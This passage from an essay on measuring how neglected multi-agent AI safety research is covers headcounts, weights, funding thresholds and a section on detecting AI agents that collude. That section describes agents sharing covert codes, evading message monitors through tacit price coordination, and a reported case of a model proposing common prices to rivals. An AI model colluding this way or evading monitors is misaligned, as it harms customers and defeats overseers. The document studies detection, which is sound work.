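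Another comment on the tractability post gives an example of this. Its writer investigated adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation may have met a milder form of the same problem in 2024, when it funded very few of its applicants.

The reply depends on why the field is small. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and expects bad reasons to be common because society is inefficient at allocating its efforts to do good. At least one such reason applies to multi-principal safety, since AI companies gain little from preventing harm to people who are not their customers. The label is also new, so even well-informed people have had little time to move into the field. These considerations make it unlikely that *k*/*E* is already equal across fields, but they do not show how far the core falls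 short.

### Unequal researchers

A headcount gives every researcher inside a border equal weight, but 80,000 Hours estimates that a field's top performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Suppose nine of the ten core researchers each produce one unit a year and the tenth produces 20, for a total of 29. A typical newcomer then adds about 0.034*k* instead of 0.1*k*, while a newcomer as productive as the tenth researcher adds *k* ln(49/29), or about 0.52*k*.

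The formula still holds for a newcomer of average quality. The average is 2.9 units, and 2.9/29 is again 0.1, so a funder who cannot predict who will excel can still use the simple figure as an expected value. But most newcomers will fall below the average, because one person raises it. For someone who expects to be typical, about a third of the simple figure is a better estimate.

In this example, choosing between the typical newcomer and the star changes the result by a factor of 15, while replacing the core-only count with the weighted one changes it by a factor of six. Trying to find one excellent person in an adjacent field could therefore be worth more than improving the estimate of that field's average weight.

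### Growth before the work bears fruit

Work begun today may have its effect when the field is much larger. If the core grew by 30% a year, its 10 people would become 37 in five years. An extra year of work would then bring a solution forward by 1/37 of a year, or about ten days, compared with about five weeks if the core had not grown. An estimate based on today's headcount might therefore overstate a newcomer's value almost fourfold.

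Faster growth also makes an early solution more likely, however. When nobody knows how difficult the problem is and effort grows steadily, the two effects nearly cancel in Cotton-Barratt's model. The value of an extra researcher-year is then roughly:

*p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

*B* is the benefit of having the solution one year sooner, *R* is current effort per year, *z* is total effort to date, and *p* is the chance of a solution before total effort reaches *y*. The growth rate enters the formula only through its effect on *z*. With *R* at 10, a 50% chance of success and *y* at 100 times *z*, an extra researcher-year is worth about 1.1% of *B*, or four days of the solution's benefits. If *R* is instead an effective effort of 60, it is worth about 16 hours.

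The cancellation fails if the work has a deadline. If developers will settle on a protocol for agents in three years, a newcomer who trains for two years contributes one year of work before then. A mover who retrains for one year contributes two years of work, minus the little that their adjacent work would have added. Over ten years, the newcomer and the mover contributed almost equally, but with this deadline the mover contributes nearly twice as much.

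Growth also affects how well a headcount approximates past work. A core of 10 researchers that has grown by 25% a year has done about 50 researcher-years of work. An adjacent field of 1,000 that has grown by 5% a year has done about 21,000. At a weight of 0.05, the adjacent field's past work counts as 1,050 core researcher-years, which makes total effective effort 22 times the core's own. A headcount at the same weight puts it at six times. Older work should probably get a lower weight than this year's. At 0.01, the adjacent field's past work counts as 210 researcher-years, and the total is 260, about five times the core's own.

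## Choosing a counting convention for a decision

In the invented field of 10 core and 1,000 adjacent researchers, the value of one more core researcher ranged from 0.001*k* to 0.1*k*, depending on who was counted as part of the field. Here *k* combines the problem's importance and tractability. The best way to count depends on who will use the number and what they can change.

| Decision | Border | Unit | Time window | Adjacent work |
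|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing $1 million among AI safety agendas | The tasks that the grant could pay for | Unsolved tasks, with the money committed to each | The years in which the grantee will spend the money | Weighted by how much it helps with each task |
| Moving into the core from an adjacent field | Multi-agent safety as a whole | People | Five to ten years, or until a known deadline | The researcher's own weight, not the field's average |
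| Comparing multi-agent safety with other problems | Every field that contributes, under one rule for all the problems | Money | An average of several years, plus known commitments | Weighted in the same way for every problem |

### A funder with $1 million

At $200,000 per researcher-year, $1 million pays for five researcher-years. The funder can specify what the grantee will do, so it makes sense to count effort task by task. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Ace (2023) argue for this kind of count in general. They point out that funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on work related to nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of it on ways to feed people afterwards, such as foods that grow without sunlight. A funder who dismissed the whole problem as crowded would miss that opportunity.

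The window should cover the years when the grantee will do the work, probably 2027 and 2028. The re-sorted core has 21 FTEs, but the 2026 call could pay for up to 25 people for two years. If all 25 were new to the field, one more researcher would enlarge the core by about 2% instead of 5%. The funder would also benefit from waiting for the list of recipients, which will show what tasks received no funding.

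Companies' plans matter for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what AI companies are likely to do may duplicate the companies' research. Ideally, funders would back different approaches, so that there is an alternative if the companies' approach fails.

Counting papers by field label would mislead this funder. The count of zero for three AI companies left out Melting Pot, a test of cooperation, so relying on it could lead the funder to pay for a similar one. Counting economists could make the problem look less neglected than it is, because the game theorists counted might all be working on something else.

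### A researcher thinking of moving

A researcher needs a wider border than a funder does. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in a comment on Linsefors and Ace's post that people can usefully aim for a problem area 5, 10 or even 20 years ahead, but that the best solutions within it normally change too much to plan around. Someone who retrains to detect collusion may find in 2030 that the task is solved or hopeless, so they should ask whether multi-agent safety as a whole will still need people.

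The suitable unit is people, because the researcher is offering time, not money. A large budget might go mostly to computing or existing teams, so it is weak evidence of whether a job will be available.

In principle, a researcher deciding whether to move into core work needs to count only the adjacent work they would give up. Suppose a mechanism designer's present work is worth half as much to multi-agent safety as core work would be. Under the earlier assumptions about retraining, moving would add 4 core researcher-years over ten years. Valuing the present work at a field average of 2% instead would give 8.8, more than twice as much.

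Personal fit may matter more than the choice of counting convention. 80,000 Hours gives it up to four points on the same scale as neglect, so a potential leader in a field scores a hundred times higher than someone badly suited to it. A commenter on Linsefors and Ace's post called these weights arbitrary because they imply that everybody should work on AI safety, even people who would be bad at it. The exact weight is a guess, but a researcher can learn more about their fit from a three-month project than from a more accurate headcount.

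### A foundation or government comparing problems

Money is usually the only unit available for comparing problems as different as pandemics and colluding agents. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem that receives $1 million a year scores 10 for neglect, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. Multi-agent safety scores about 9.3 if only the Cooperative AI Foundation's spending in 2024 counts, and between 4.3 and 5.5 if all four adjacent fields count in full. The choice of border can therefore shift the score by about four or five points, which is enough to reverse a comparison between problems.

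A foundation can compare neglect fairly across problems only by using the same counting rule for each. If it counts every public health budget as pandemic work but only grants labelled "multi-agent" as multi-agent work, multi-agent safety will look more neglected whether or not it is.

Counting people and counting money can also produce different scores for the same problem. When they differ, 80,000 Hours uses the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are. Adding the 2026 call and ARIA's Scaling Trust programme to the foundation's spending lowers the money score to about 7 or 7.6, while the core headcount of 21 still scores 9.4. The money score is better here because the headcount predates much of that funding.

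*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that a single country or year may contain a much larger share of the total for one problem than for another, so limiting a comparison this way to save work can mislead. For example, British public spending includes ARIA's budget of nearly £50 million, so a comparison limited to Britain would make multi-agent safety look far better funded than it is in most countries.

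A government may not be allowed to base the decision on a single number. British officials appraise proposals with HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026). According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition restricts summary measures of social value to comparisons between different ways of meeting the same objectives. An official could use such a measure to choose between two methods of detecting collusion, but not to rank collusion against flooding.

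### For and against counting by task

Counting by task includes people whose work is useful, whatever their field is called. It also keeps the estimated value of a project on voting among learning agents from depending on whether someone files it under social choice or MARL.

One drawback is that tasks are hard to count correctly. Linsefors and Ace gave rainforest protection as another neglected solution, with only a "lonely few" organisations working on it. A commenter who works with data on climate philanthropy replied that almost nothing else in climate philanthropy is as well funded. A count that misses a movement that large could easily miss a group as small as six econometricians at a competition authority.

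A neglected task may still compete with many other approaches to the same problem. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, described a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to chosen targets. The company has almost no competitors in aptamer sensors but faces massive competition in diagnostic tests. Similarly, only a few people may be working on one method of detecting collusion while many others are trying to make collusion unprofitable. If those others succeed, the detection method will be worth less.

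Splitting a task can make it look more neglected than it is. If a funder divides one task into ten equal parts, each part has a tenth of the people and a tenth of the importance, so the value of another researcher should stay the same. It's easy to adjust the number of people and forget to adjust the importance.

Finally, choosing a good task within an unpromising area may achieve little. Carl Shulman, another commenter, cited estimates that cash given to the global poor does about 100 times as much direct good as consumption in rich countries, and that bed nets against malaria do over 1,000 times as much. On these figures, choosing to help the global poor multiplies the good done by about 100, and choosing bed nets over cash multiplies it by about ten more. Task counts are therefore more useful to a funder who has already settled on AI safety than to a foundation still choosing among problems.

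### Who works on detecting collusion

Suppose the task is to detect when AI agents with different owners coordinate in a way that harms customers or defeats an overseer. Some of the people working on it are AI safety researchers. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes a test for private codes that compares how a suspected partner and an outsider in the same role respond to a message. If the partner acts on the wording more than the outsider does, the sender and the partner may share a code. The test is run in a simulated market where buyers and sellers make offers continuously.

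Interpretability researchers look inside the models instead. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) applies probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. It traces the task to economics, citing a 2003 paper by Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye on detecting collusion.

Much of the practical experience comes from people who have probably never used the label "multi-agent safety". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators screen bids for signs of collusion, such as unusually similar prices or generators withholding capacity together. In public procurement, researchers have trained programs to recognise rigged bids, and programs trained on one country's cases have worked well in others.

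Marketplace operators might do similar work. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers' agents learn to keep prices high just by watching each other. They exchange no messages, so a message monitor can't detect this, but the marketplace can spot the matching price rises and suspend the agents.

Lawyers help decide what a detector should look for. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) discusses a case that the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". It may be impossible to attribute intent in the traditional sense to such an agent, which complicates any law that depends on intent.

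| Group | Usually labelled multi-agent safety? | Counts towards this task? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who test agents' messages for codes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability researchers who study collusion | Sometimes | Yes, if owners give access to their models |
| Econometricians and regulators who screen prices and bids | No | Yes, with a weight for how well the screens work on AI agents |
| Marketplace staff who monitor agents | No | Yes |
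| Companies that find collusion in tests | Sometimes | Partly |
| Lawyers who define unlawful coordination | No | Partly |
| Auction designers who make collusion harder | No | No, unless the task includes prevention |

The weights change considerably when the models have different owners. A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which rival owners have little reason to provide. A price screen needs only market data, so it may be the easiest method to use, even though it is the least likely to appear in a core count. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade detection and that harmful collusion is hard to distinguish from useful cooperation, so success with human cartels is not enough to give price screens full weight.

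### A break-even test

Most decisions require knowing only whether the relevance weight is above or below the value at which the best option changes.

Suppose another AI safety agenda offers 0.02*k* per researcher. If returns are logarithmic and adjacent work substitutes for core work, an extra core researcher in the invented field is worth *k* divided by effective effort. With *w* as the relevance weight, core work is the better choice when:

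*k* / (10 + 1,000*w*) > 0.02*k*

10 + 1,000*w* < 50

*w* < 0.04

Core work is therefore the better choice only if the 1,000 adjacent researchers together contribute less than 40 core researchers would. This threshold depends heavily on the value of work on the other agenda.

| Value per researcher in the other agenda | Core work wins if the weight is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05*k* | 0.01 |
| 0.02*k* | 0.04 |
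| 0.01*k* | 0.09 |
| 0.005*k* | 0.19 |

These thresholds apply to adding one researcher. If $1 million brings in five at once, diminishing returns within the core lower the 0.04 threshold to about 0.0375, assuming the other agenda is large enough to absorb five people without diminishing returns.

British officials call such a threshold a switching value. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* quotes the Green Book's 2020 definition of the term as the value of an important input at which a recommended option would become pointless. The 2018 definition also covered a switch to another option, which is closer to the funder's situation.

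A threshold is more useful than a neglect score because it takes the alternative into account and so shows which disagreements would change the decision. If the alternative to core work is an agenda worth 0.02*k*, two advisers who set the weight at 0.01 and 0.03 should both choose core work, which they value at 0.05*k* and 0.025*k*, even though their neglect scores differ by a factor of two. Advisers who set the weight at 0.03 and 0.05 get closer values (0.025*k* and 0.017*k*) but should choose differently.

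The test also shows when better evidence is worth paying for. The range for MARL's weight was 0.3% to 10%, which includes the 4% threshold. If each doubling of the weight within that range is equally likely, core work has about a 74% chance of being worth more than the other agenda, and its average value is 0.039*k*, nearly twice the other agenda's. A funder could reasonably choose core work without further research.

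The less tidy figures for the actual field give a different answer. If the core has 21 researchers and adjacent fields contribute the equivalent of 10 to 330 more, one more core researcher is worth between 0.003*k* and 0.032*k*. The middle guess of 70 gives 0.011*k*, so an agenda offering 0.02*k* would be the better choice. But nobody has shown that any real agenda offers that much, and if adjacent work complements core work, one more core researcher could be worth several times more.

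tlevin, in *tlevin's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, would go further and largely drop neglectedness. tlevin considers the concept overused and wants people to look directly at a cause's importance and tractability at current margins. That is sound advice when someone can judge what the next grant would achieve. For research whose results are hard to foresee, a count with a threshold is a reasonable substitute.

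### Can people pick weights to suit themselves?

In the invented field, core work wins with a weight of 0.01 and loses with a weight of 0.10. Both weights are within the range for MARL, so someone can choose the one that gives the result they want. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* uses the term "conclusion-laundering" for estimates that just restate their author's opinion in numbers.

Leaving weights out wouldn't solve this, because that implies a weight of zero or one, and both are harder to defend than anything from 0.01 to 0.10. But people can limit their freedom to pick convenient weights by setting ranges before they know what the other agenda offers. They could also ask someone from the adjacent field to check the ranges. If the ranking flips within a range, they should report where it flips, because the weights have not settled which option ranks higher.

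Importance and neglect also need the same border, but a shared border can still mislead. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people. An advocate adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone to the problem, making it about 1,000 times as important. The problem still looks just as neglected because hardly anyone is trying to reach them. If the advocate then assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the plan seems at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the original 100 people. Adding every AI-related conflict between states to multi-agent safety could have the same effect. The border should include only the part of the problem that the extra work could plausibly reach.

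Testing one input at a time can hide how much the answer changes, because a person's opinions about different inputs tend to be related. A pessimist about human coordination might think technical work is twice as valuable as the standard estimate and give adjacent work a weight of 0.02. The other agenda is then worth only 0.01 of the pessimist's *k*, the threshold rises to 0.09, and core work is clearly the better choice. An optimist might halve the value of technical work and set the weight at 0.06. The threshold then falls to 0.015, and core work is the worse choice. A funder should calculate both cases and ask which view of coordination is more believable.

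### What a published estimate should state

- The decision it is for, and the main alternative.
- The problem in one sentence, with the same border for importance and effort.
- The unit, and for money, whether the figure is committed, awarded or spent.
- The period covered, including any large commitments for later years.
- Where its authors looked for relevant work, and whom that search would probably miss.
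- The weight range for each adjacent field, who set it and when, and how the count handles people who belong to several fields.
- The assumed returns, and whether adjacent work replaces core work or makes it more productive.
- The value of the least certain input at which the ranking flips.
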